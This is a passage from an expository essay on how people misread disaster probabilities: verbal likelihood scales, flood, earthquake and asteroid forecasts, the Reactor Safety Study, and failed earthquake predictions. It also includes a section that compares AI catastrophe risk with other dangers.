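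Doyle and colleagues worry that people who discount today's risk will put off preparing. But participants in McClure and colleagues' study said they were equally likely to prepare at any point in the window, even when they thought the risk changed. The late bias therefore seems real, but it may not stop many people from preparing.

Misreading the time window can affect more urgent decisions. In *Uncertainty and decision making*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate an imaginary town near a volcano. More of them chose to evacuate in the less dangerous of two scenarios, because they misunderstood how the probability related to the time window. For example, a town with a 20% chance of an eruption every day has a 79% chance of one within a week, so it is in more danger than a town with a 50% chance over the week, even though 50% sounds worse.

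### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

During Exercise Ruaumoko, a rehearsal in 2007–08 for a volcanic eruption in Auckland, scientists told emergency managers that an eruption was "likely in the next 2-3 days". The managers had to decide what "likely" meant. In an experiment by Brun and Teigen, described by Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, people took the word to mean a 67% chance on average, but a reading of 51% or 83% would not have been unusual.

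The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, tries to avoid this problem by assigning a range of probabilities to each term. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues asked their participants what probability each term conveyed and compared the answers with the IPCC's ranges from 2001:

| Term | IPCC range in 2001 | Scientists whose best estimate fell in it | Others whose best estimate fell in it |
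|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | under 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 72% | 54% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 75% | 68% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 88% | 87% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% | 63% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 34% | 27% |
| Virtually certain | over 99% | 2% | 7% |

The test's design partly explains the poor results at the two ends. Participants answered by moving a slider, which makes it hard to pick a number below 1%, and a range one point wide is much easier to miss than one 33 points wide. But the scientists did little better than everyone else, so training doesn't seem to solve the problem.

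Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each term could mean. For "unlikely", only 19% of participants put both figures between 10% and 33%, and 20% put both outside that range.

Organisations that publish such scales do not agree with one another, or always with their own earlier versions:

| Scale | Meaning of "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001 | 10–33% |
| IPCC, since 2007 | 0–33% |
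| US intelligence agencies (Intelligence Community Directive 203) | 20–45% |
| UK intelligence agencies (the "probability yardstick") | about 25–35% |

The IPCC called a 15% chance "unlikely" in 2001 and still does, but an American intelligence analyst would call it "very unlikely". The British probability yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges so that analysts don't argue over whether something has a 36% or 37% chance.

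A published scale lets writers use a probability word consistently and lets careful readers look up its meaning. But people find it hard to set aside the meaning they normally give a word. The scales also don't specify a time window, so the writer still has to add one.

Verbal probability scales are least useful for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, and the US intelligence community's scale starts at 1%. The IPCC would use the same words for a one in 200 chance of disaster and a one in 20 million chance, although the first is 100,000 times larger.

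The severity of an event can also change how people interpret a phrase describing its probability. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which people took a "slight chance" of cancer to be more probable than a "slight chance" of a sprained ankle. A reader who sees "a slight chance of human extinction" may therefore assume a higher probability than the writer meant.

People can make different decisions when the same forecast is given in words instead of numbers. In the imaginary volcanic town, fewer participants chose evacuation after reading a verbal forecast than after reading the equivalent numbers, and participants found the words more ambiguous. The difference was larger among scientists.

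Even when a probability is given as a number, people can interpret it differently. After Exercise Ruaumoko, some participants said they saw a 50% chance as low, while others saw it as high enough to require immediate action. The volcanologist Jan Lindsay (2021) writes in *So hard to know when volcanoes will blow* that many people don't think a one in five chance and a 20% probability are equally likely.

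Advice to forecasters also conflicts. One set of international guidelines for volcanic crises recommends using probabilities to make verbal assessments more precise. Another recommends using percentages "carefully and sparingly" because the public often misunderstands them. David Budescu and his colleagues, who studied how people read the IPCC's terms, suggest printing the word and the number together, as in "unlikely (10–20%)". This seems the safest choice, because readers who find percentages difficult still have the word, and nobody has to look up what the word means.

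### Scales that combine likelihood and severity

People often care more about how bad a disaster would be than about how often it happens. *Effects of flood risk visualization format on house purchasing decisions* (Dobson, Miles-Wilson and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey by Bell and Tobin in which 49% of respondents said a flood's depth concerned them most. Another 42% chose depth and frequency together, and nobody chose frequency alone.

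Dobson and colleagues asked 18 people who had bought or were looking for homes to choose a house from each of 108 pairs. Participants picked the house with the lower flood risk less often with an official flood map than with a table or a cartoon of a house with the water level drawn on it. The sample was tiny, and the table and cartoon gave the depth of the water, which the map did not, so the extra information may have helped more than the layout.

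Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to rate asteroids that might hit the Earth within the next century. The rating is a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the chance of a collision and the energy it would release. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a small area, and level 4 means the same chance of one that could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

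In early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. Astronomers put the chance of an impact in 2032 at slightly more than 1%, but anyone who heard only "three out of ten" could have thought it was 30%. Astronomers had already changed the label for levels 2 to 4 in 2005, from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", because most such objects turn out to be harmless.

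Combining two quantities into one number also produces some odd rankings. A small asteroid that will certainly hit the Earth, perhaps in an empty desert, ranks at level 8. A huge one with a substantial chance of causing a global catastrophe ranks only at level 7, though most people would surely worry more about the huge one.

The UK government keeps the two quantities apart in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could seriously affect the country. It plots each risk on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Both refer to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a severe but plausible version of the event. The 2023 edition uses these steps for likelihood:

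| Step | Chance of the scenario within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because analysts find it harder to foresee what attackers will do. Readers can easily miss this difference when they compare two risks on the same row. A 5–25% chance over five years is about 1–6% a year, but over two years it is about 3–13% a year.

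The grid is useful for deciding which emergencies need a plan, but it groups very different extreme cases together. The top step for impact starts at about 1,000 deaths in the UK, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would be on the same step as one that killed everybody. The bottom step for likelihood also covers both one chance in 1,000 and one in a billion.

### Admitting that the number is uncertain

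Budescu and his colleagues recommend giving a range that matches how uncertain the forecasters are. It is unclear whether this makes readers trust the forecasters more. Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes several studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which an agency or company announces that a substance adds a cancer risk of one in a million. The announcement also gives a higher and a lower figure that the true risk might be. The lower figure is one in 10 million in some versions and zero in others.

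People tended to agree that the organisation seemed more honest when it gave the range, but many thought it might also be less competent. They often assumed that scientists who gave a range didn't know their job or were protecting their employer. Few realised that the scientists gave a range because the calculation was difficult.

These studies asked people directly whether the range made the organisation seem honest or incompetent, which may have suggested both ideas to them. A stronger test would be to give half the participants a range and the other half a single figure, and compare how much each group trusted the source. Cancer risks from a chemical are also quite different from earthquake forecasts. Johnson and Slovic planned to study how people in Japan and California react when seismologists stress how uncertain their forecasts are.

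The wider research that Doyle, Johnston and colleagues review is also divided, with some studies finding that admitting uncertainty raised trust and others that it lowered trust. A range can also raise or lower concern depending on what readers already think. Those who want to do nothing can point to the bottom figure, and those who are already worried can point to the top one.

Forecasters still have good reason to give a range when the uncertainty would affect a decision, as it does at Nankai. But they should explain what the range means, or readers may take "20–50%" as the lowest and highest possible values.

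### One flood risk in five formats

The owner of the house by the river could receive any of these warnings:

| Warning | How the owner might misread it |
|---|---|
| "Your house is in the path of the 100-year flood." | Floods keep to a schedule, so after one there won't be another for decades. |
| "Your house has a 1% chance of flooding each year." | The risk is still only 1% over the whole mortgage. |
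| "Your house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in the next 30 years." | The flood will probably come near the end, so there is plenty of time to prepare. |
| "A flood at your house this year is very unlikely." | It won't happen. |
| "Your house has a 0.5–2% chance of flooding each year." | The experts don't know what they're doing, or the true figure is whichever end suits the owner. |

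The last warning is for a case where hydrologists are unsure of the rate. Over 30 years, their range becomes a 14–45% chance of a flood, and whether flood doors are worth buying could easily depend on where in that range the true chance lies.

A better warning would combine several of these and correct the most likely mistakes: "Your house has about a 1% chance of flooding this year, and the same chance every year after that. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 26%. A flood last year would not make you any safer this year." If Bell and Tobin's respondents are typical, the owner will also want to know how deep the water would be. The experiments tested these elements separately, so an official should try the full warning on a few dozen residents before printing it.

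## Comparing one danger with another

Someone who learns that a river has a 1% chance of flooding their house this year has some idea of what 1% means. Much smaller chances are harder to picture. If a chemical plant has a one in a million chance each year of an accident that kills people nearby, few of its neighbours could say whether that is good for a chemical plant, or how much more they should worry at one in 100,000. Risk communicators therefore often compare an unfamiliar danger with a familiar one, such as driving.

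Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people can tell such numbers apart by giving them the probability of a serious accident at a chemical facility and looking at how their reactions changed with the number. According to Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), people offered about the same insurance premium on average whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, even though the first risk is 100 times the last. They also offered much the same for 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, so the problem extends beyond extremely small chances.

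Each participant considered only one of these risks. Most educated people who saw both numbers would know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in a million, but someone who sees only one has nothing to judge it against. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this a problem of "evaluability". It affects larger numbers too. *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a study of online risk calculators, gives the example of a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer, which many readers couldn't classify as high or low.

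Showing people several probabilities together helps less than one might expect. Sunstein describes a survey in which over 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its size varied widely. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. Nobody in these surveys actually had to pay, and Sunstein expects people to be more sensitive to such differences in real markets.

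Strong feelings can make people even less sensitive to probability. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The probability made far less difference when the threat was a painful electric shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, 2011) found that people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay the same to remove the risk even if it was ten times larger. Human extinction is more frightening than either, so many readers may react to a 0.1% chance of it much as they would to a 10% chance.

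Comparing a danger with familiar risks can help, but one comparison is not enough. Kunreuther and colleagues tried comparisons with deaths in car accidents and concluded that people need fairly rich context, with scenarios that evoke their own sense of danger and sit at known points on the probability scale. For example, a plant that gives each neighbour a 1 in 100,000 lifetime chance of dying is less dangerous than bee and wasp stings but more dangerous than lightning. People learn little from hearing only that the plant is "safer than driving", because many other things are also safer than driving.

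Charts called risk ladders apply this idea by marking familiar risks along a line. The line often rises by factors of ten to cover a wide range, so a risk one step higher is ten times as large. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that research on these ladders has had inconsistent results, and that readers may not be able to judge the relative sizes of risks on such a scale.

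### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a reactor disaster was, but no American power plant had had one. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a study that used fault trees and event trees to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an official at the commission, wondered beforehand whether they dared to attempt such a study "till we really know how". Earlier estimates had differed greatly, and nuclear power was so controversial that the result was certain to attract publicity.

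The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study in 1975 as WASH-1400. Charts in the executive summary compared how often accidents at 100 reactors, dam failures, air crashes, fires, hurricanes and meteorites would kill a given number of people. The line for reactors ran far below most of the others and close to the line for meteorites, so a reader could easily conclude that reactors were no more worrying than meteorites.

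But the lines came from different kinds of evidence. Dams had failed and aircraft had crashed often enough for people to count the deaths. The reactor line came from a long series of calculations about accidents that had never happened. The charts also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, leaving out those who would die of cancer years later. A reactor accident could cause many of these later deaths and a dam failure almost none, so the charts made reactors look safer by comparison than they were.

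In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the government's regulatory staff found the study optimistic about some consequences but agreed that the risk from reactors was smaller than most others people face. According to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people widely quoted the study's summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe, and Rasmussen was still doing so in the autumn of 1978.

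By then the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had objected to the summary, and Congressman Morris Udall had written to the NRC about his misgivings. The NRC explained in its January 1979 policy statement that it had responded to Udall by setting up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group delivered its report in September 1978 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

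Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". He also praised the method. His criticism weakens the comparison even if the central estimate was right. Suppose the best estimate makes reactors as dangerous as meteorites, but the true risk could be 100 times higher or lower. Someone who remembers only the comparison with meteorites would not know that reactors might be 100 times more dangerous.

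The review was harsher about the summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the review's conclusion that the summary was "a poor description of the contents" of the study and had "lent itself to misuse". On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable.

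Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody at the time, so it didn't refute the summary, whose charts were about deaths. The study's method outlasted its summary. The NRC told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for the study as a whole, and Zimmerman and Bier trace modern risk assessment back to the study. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, claimed that Lewis had found little that wasn't already in its own 1975 reviews. If so, specialists had known about the weaknesses for three years while other people went on quoting the summary.

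Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) advised managers of chemical plants on how to talk to people living nearby in their manual *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* warns that comparisons meant to make a risk look small irritate people, who know the company wants them to worry less. Sandman wrote in 2001 that later research hadn't supported all of the manual's advice, but that its warning about the worst comparisons, those between a risk that makes people angry and one that doesn't, still held. A family may be angry because nobody asked them before building the plant, and hearing that their car is more dangerous doesn't address that complaint.

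### Asteroids, pandemics, bombs and revolvers

People who compare AI with other dangers usually want listeners to take it more seriously, but listeners may assume more similarity than the speaker has shown. If they hear that AI is "like an asteroid", they may suppose that someone has calculated the chance of an AI catastrophe as carefully as astronomers calculate orbits.

Four properties of a danger affect how well its probability can guide people thinking about AI. If there is a record of past events, people can count how often the danger has occurred. If the rate is stable, the count also applies to the future. A known mechanism lets people estimate the probability without waiting for disasters, and work out which precautions would help. And if the danger is independent of human choice, its probability won't change because people hear about it and react.

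| Danger | Record of past events | Stable rate | Known mechanism | Independent of human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Yes | Roughly, or changing in a regular way | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroid impacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone can deflect the asteroid |
| Pandemics | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear war | One case, in 1945 | No | Yes | No |
| Reactor accidents | A few | No, it varies with design and operation | Yes | No |
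| Russian roulette | Unnecessary, since the odds are known | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI catastrophe | No | No | Disputed | No |

In *Time* magazine in 2023, Max Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He pointed to a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI similar odds. People would presumably rush to deflect the asteroid, so he thought they should treat AI with the same urgency.

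This is a good argument that a 10% chance of extinction is far too high to ignore, but it doesn't make the 10% for AI as reliable as an astronomer's figure. In his book *Risk*, the journalist Dan Gardner puts the yearly chance of an impact at 1 in 250 for a 30-metre asteroid, 1 in 10,000 for a 100-metre one and 1 in 50,000 for a 300-metre one. When astronomers find a particular asteroid on a worrying path, further observations normally push its chance of impact towards 0 or 100%, but AI researchers have no equivalent observations to make.

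Astronomers can also calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody intervenes. It's hard to say what that assumption would mean for AI, because people build the systems, and companies want their products to follow instructions. Two researchers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while one assumes that safety work continues at its present pace and the other assumes that it stops.

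The best-known comparison of AI with other dangers is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

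Pandemics have a long record, but their rate changes as people travel more, clear forests and run more laboratories. Their danger also partly overlaps with that of AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people use AI to make weapons or lose control of it. If someone used AI to design a virus, the later steps would be familiar from other pandemics, and the main uncertainty would be how much the AI had helped. Experts disagree much more about how, or whether, people could lose control of AI.

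Nuclear war is a closer match. People build the weapons and decide whether to use them, and there are too few past cases to give a reliable rate. The main difference is that people agree on what a nuclear weapon does. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says of AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

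LeCun's comparison is less precise than it sounds. The decades without a nuclear war are compatible with any yearly chance up to 3.9%, so an AI risk that is "a lot less likely" could be 0.3% a year or one in a billion. How reassuring the comparison is depends on how likely the reader thinks nuclear war is.

Groups adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI, such as Wisakanto and colleagues, use the reactor engineers' method without claiming that the two dangers are equally likely. This seems worth doing even if the resulting probabilities are unreliable. But Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves and still greatly understated its uncertainty, so anyone who gives a precise figure for AI with much less data should expect to understate the uncertainty even more.

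Bengio has described the current path of AI development as "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In the ordinary game, a player loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. The odds and the mechanism are clear, so the game is a poor model of what anyone knows about AI. The comparison works much better as a complaint about consent. AI developers choose to take the gamble, as the player does, but they also put everyone else at risk.

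The phrase also leaves open how the danger changes with repetition. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of dying on each shot stays at 1 in 6, and the chance of dying within four shots is about 52%. If the player spins only once, the chance of dying on the next shot rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 4, and so on, until the sixth shot is certain to kill anyone who has survived the first five. The single spin might fit AI better if each generation is more dangerous than the last. A player also gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger, whereas AI developers hope for new medicines and great wealth. Someone who expects those benefits could accept Bengio's view of the danger and still reject the comparison.

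### Preparing for an earthquake without a date

A comparison with earthquakes is a natural reply to anyone who dismisses a warning because it has no date. Nobody knows when the Hayward Fault will rupture, but people in Oakland still have good reason to strengthen their houses. No prominent AI researcher is closely associated with this comparison.

Suppose bolting a house to its foundations costs $5,000 and would prevent $50,000 of damage in a large earthquake. If the chance of one in the next 30 years is 30%, the expected saving is $15,000, three times the cost. If we ignore interest, the saving is the same whether the earthquake comes in the second year or the twenty-ninth, so the owner needs a probability over the life of the house but not a date.

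The comparison with an earthquake in Oakland answers the objection about dates, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Seismologists can estimate a figure like 30% because they have a catalogue of past earthquakes and measurements of how fast the plates move. There is no catalogue of past AI catastrophes, so the comparison doesn't answer the critics' argument that AI has no suitable reference class.

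But the owner doesn't need the exact probability. Bolting the house is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%, since 10% of $50,000 is $5,000. A government can reason about AI in the same way. It might support a cheap precaution, such as independent inspections of the most capable systems, even if the chance of catastrophe is very small. To justify halting AI development for decades, it would need to believe the chance is much larger, or place an enormous value on what people stand to lose.

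Comparing an AI catastrophe to an earthquake is most misleading about human choice. People can't stop an earthquake, so they limit the damage with stronger buildings and stores of water. But they do decide whether to build an AI system, how to test it and whether to release it. Someone who relies on the comparison may overlook the option of not causing the catastrophe, and may forget that somebody would be responsible for it.

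People's response to a forecast can also change the probability of some catastrophes. A USGS estimate can persuade people to strengthen their houses, but it doesn't affect whether the fault ruptures. If a warning about AI persuades governments to restrict dangerous systems, it may lower the chance of a catastrophe, and the person who gave it could then look like an alarmist.

People also learn from earthquakes. Engineers study the buildings that fell, and governments tighten building codes before the next earthquake. People could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but not from one that caused extinction.

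### Comparing attitudes instead of frequencies

Defenders of these comparisons can reply that the four properties are the wrong test, because the speaker is recommending an attitude, not claiming a frequency. A parent who tells a child to treat every gun as if it were loaded isn't estimating how many guns are loaded. Likewise, the 2023 statement calls for giving AI the same priority as pandemics, without suggesting that extinction from AI is as likely as a pandemic.

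Suppose a pandemic that would kill 20 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 200,000 lives a year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 400 times as many, so a yearly chance of only 1 in 40,000 would give the same expected loss. Someone could therefore consistently think that AI was hundreds of times less likely than a pandemic to cause a disaster and still give the two equal priority.

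But the signatory must still think the chance of extinction from AI is above some minimum. At one in a billion a year, the expected loss would be eight lives a year, and spending as much on AI as on pandemics would be hard to defend unless the loss of all future generations counted for a great deal. No one could take the same attitude towards every imaginable cause of extinction. The defenders' reply therefore shows that the frequencies need not be equal, but the signatory still needs a rough probability.

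Comparing two dangers can mislead listeners about how likely each one is. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people use familiar scenarios to judge how likely an unfamiliar danger is, so someone who hears AI mentioned alongside pandemics may conclude that the two are about equally likely. A speaker can reduce this risk by saying how the dangers are alike. For example, the speaker could say that AI and nuclear war are both dangers that people create and could avoid, but that nobody can calculate the chance of either from past cases.

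The manual for chemical plants also advises a company facing a serious risk to admit that the risk is serious, offer comparisons that show this, and concentrate on what it is doing to reduce the danger. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement did the first two, but the statement was a single sentence, too short to describe what they were doing to reduce the danger.

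## What happens to trust when a probability changes or nothing happens

A forecaster who names a date for a disaster can lose people's trust if the date passes without one. Giving only a small yearly chance may avoid such a clear test, but the forecaster then has to keep people listening through long periods in which nothing happens.

### The late earthquake at Parkfield

The seismologists who expected an earthquake at Parkfield by 1993 based that date on a straight line fitted to past earthquakes. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) numbered the local earthquakes of about magnitude 6 since 1857 and plotted the numbers against the years. The earthquakes of 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922 and 1966 fell very close to a line that spaced them 21.7 years apart. Extending the line put the next one in January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either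 side.

The Parkfield forecast left out the earthquake of 1934, which came about ten years too early. The model could explain an early earthquake, because a smaller one nearby could set off the fault before it reached its breaking point. But the model included nothing that could hold the fault together past that point, so it could not explain a late earthquake.

Leaving out 1934 made the forecast look much more precise. The same calculation with all six dates gives 1983, with a range of about 17 years either side. The earthquake that came in September 2004 would still have fallen outside that range, but by five years instead of eleven.

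The miss did little harm to the public, since few people live at Parkfield. *Memories of the Future* contrasts it with a forecast that Jim Whitcomb, a seismologist at Caltech, made in the 1970s for an area next to the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Whitcomb called the forecast "a test of a hypothesis" and gave it twelve months. *People* magazine wrote about him, and a city councilman threatened to sue both him and Caltech. No earthquake came. Scientists who saw this would have had good reason never to name a date in public.

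Scientists could learn from Parkfield because Bakun and Lindh had written down what they expected. But *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that their prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake matching it could quite easily have happened by chance. It also criticizes later versions of the model for having more adjustable parameters, which make them harder to falsify. Admitting more uncertainty is often the right response to a failed prediction, but it makes the next failure easier to explain away.

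### Iben Browning's 50%

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, between 1 and 5 December 1990. He thought unusually strong tides would trigger it. He also gave roughly even odds for large earthquakes in Tokyo and on the Hayward Fault. David Stewart, who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, passed on the claim that there was an 87% chance of at least one of the three (1 − 0.5³).

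*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports no earthquake as large as magnitude 6 anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. If Browning's odds were sound, there was still a one in eight chance that none of the three earthquakes would happen, so he could have blamed bad luck. The better reason to reject his claim, available long before December, was that he had never published his method in enough detail for other scientists to test it.

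Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. Up to 40,000 of the state's students stayed home on 3 December because their schools were closed. One family from Marked Tree, Arkansas, fled to Nashville, and their house burned down while they were away.

State Farm, an insurance company, received about 2,000 applications a day in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. The danger from the fault was the same before and after that date. Many of these customers seem to have wanted insurance because of the date Browning gave, and lost interest when it passed.

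Seismologists handled the episode badly. Many ignored Browning at first and hoped the story would go away. When reporters called, scientists and emergency planners often said that nobody can predict earthquakes, but that a damaging one is always possible near New Madrid. Both statements are true, but as Spence and colleagues point out, people took the first to mean that Browning couldn't be right and the second to mean that he might be.

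Comparing the probabilities would have been clearer. If a large earthquake strikes the area once every 200 years on average, the chance of one in any given five days is about 1 in 15,000, while Browning was claiming 1 in 2.

A federal panel rejected Browning's prediction in October 1990. *Memories of the Future* argues that this inadvertently built up the story, while Spence and colleagues think the rejection came too late and got too little publicity. They point to Memphis, where the local university rebutted Browning repeatedly and people seemed calmer. This is only one city, but it suggests that it is better to rebut such predictions early and repeatedly.

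The seismologists also faced the risk that an earthquake would coincide by chance with Browning's prediction, which would have convinced many people that his method worked. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted Thomas Heaton of the USGS, who was praying that there would be no earthquake, "because if there is I'll never get anything done for months."

### Thirty quiet years

A small probability has the opposite weakness, because nothing that is likely to happen will refute it. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. As with the 100-year flood, the first expert's figure gives a 74% chance of 30 years without the disaster. The other's gives 97%. If 30 quiet years follow, they favour the lower figure by a factor of

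0.97 / 0.74 ≈ 1.3

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two experts should now assign 57% probability to the lower figure and 43% to the higher one. The evidence would favour the lower figure by a factor of 20 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe.

If the disaster does happen, however, the evidence from that one year favours the higher figure by a factor of ten, and it would take about 250 quiet years to cancel it out. Both experts will therefore probably retire without being shown to be wrong, although by then the public may well have decided that the one who said 1% was an alarmist.

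Formal scoring doesn't solve the problem. The most common method, the Brier score, takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. Here is how they treat forecasts of 1% and 0.01%:

| Score for one forecast | 1% | 0.01% | Difference |
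|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, event | 0.980 | 0.9998 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, event | 4.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

When nothing happens, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. Someone who gives an everyday event 70% instead of 60% improves their Brier score by 0.07 if it happens, which is 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore round every rare danger down to zero and still have an excellent average score. Superforecasters became known through tournaments that used Brier scores, so their results are weak evidence of skill with probabilities below 1%.

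The Brier score also hardly separates the two forecasters if the disaster does happen. Both get nearly the worst possible score of 1, even though one thought the disaster was 100 times less likely than the other did. The logarithmic score penalises the 0.01% forecast much more heavily than the other and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%, which discourages forecasters from dismissing a danger completely.

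But using the logarithmic score doesn't make the quiet years stronger evidence. The gap between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the factor by which events favour one over the other. For the experts who said 1% and 0.1%, the gap after 30 quiet years is 0.27, which converts back to the same factor of 1.3.

Testing many forecasts together works better than testing one alone. If 1,000 separate places each have a 1% chance of a disaster this year, about ten should have one. If each has a 0.01% chance, probably none will. *SSA Presidential Address*, Shearer's speech to the Seismological Society of America, describes a programme that tests earthquake models against later earthquakes in roughly this way. So far, well-known models seem to do only slightly better than much simpler ones, and firm conclusions about the largest earthquakes could take decades or centuries.

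Shearer worries more that the models give false reassurance in some places than that they exaggerate the danger in others. Nobody can test forecasts of a danger such as human extinction by pooling results from many places, because there is only one planet to observe.

### Bombay Beach

People learn the outcome sooner when a forecast covers only a few days, but those who publish it have little time to correct mistakes. On 26 September 2016, a swarm of more than 150 small earthquakes began near Bombay Beach, California, close to the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. The largest had a magnitude of 4.3. The following morning, a council of seismologists that advises the state put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more over the next week at between 0.03% and 1%.

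The normal chance of a great earthquake is about 1 in 6,000 a week, according to Lin's (2016) *Los Angeles Times* article, *Spreading the word on earthquake risks*. The swarm had therefore made one between 2 and 60 times as likely as usual, but there was still at least a 99% chance that none would happen.

CalOES, the state's emergency office, then published the council's percentages but attached them to the wrong event, according to its *Background of the September 2016 Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm*. Its notice gave a 0.03% to 1% chance of another earthquake of magnitude 4.3 or more, when the true chance was about 30%.

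A resident who read the notice would have concluded that even another minor earthquake was very unlikely. One could easily have struck, and the scientists would then have looked incompetent. Members of the council complained that the notice put them in an untenable position by attributing to them figures they had never given.

The USGS had published the right numbers hours before the state's notice, so the public had two official versions. Some news outlets repeated one and some the other. In *#EarthquakeAdvisory*, McBride, Llenos and colleagues (2020) also found that reporters used "probability", "likelihood", "chance" and "possibility" interchangeably.

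CalOES corrected the magnitude on 30 September, after the *Los Angeles Times* asked about it. By then nearly all of the extra danger had passed. The chance that one earthquake will set off another falls quickly, roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the period from the first hour to the tenth holds about as much risk as the period from the tenth to the hundredth. A correction that takes three days is no use to most of the people who needed it, though a mistake in a 30-year forecast could be corrected a month late with little harm.

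Asked about the episode, a deputy director of the emergency office told Lin, "Does that mean we think we did something wrong? No." But he said the office could look for a better procedure.

Scientists also disagreed about whether the public needed the forecast. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada said the chance had gone from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely", and he didn't think that information was very useful. James Goltz, a former state emergency manager, replied that missing a magnitude 7 earthquake would be far more serious than forgetting an umbrella.

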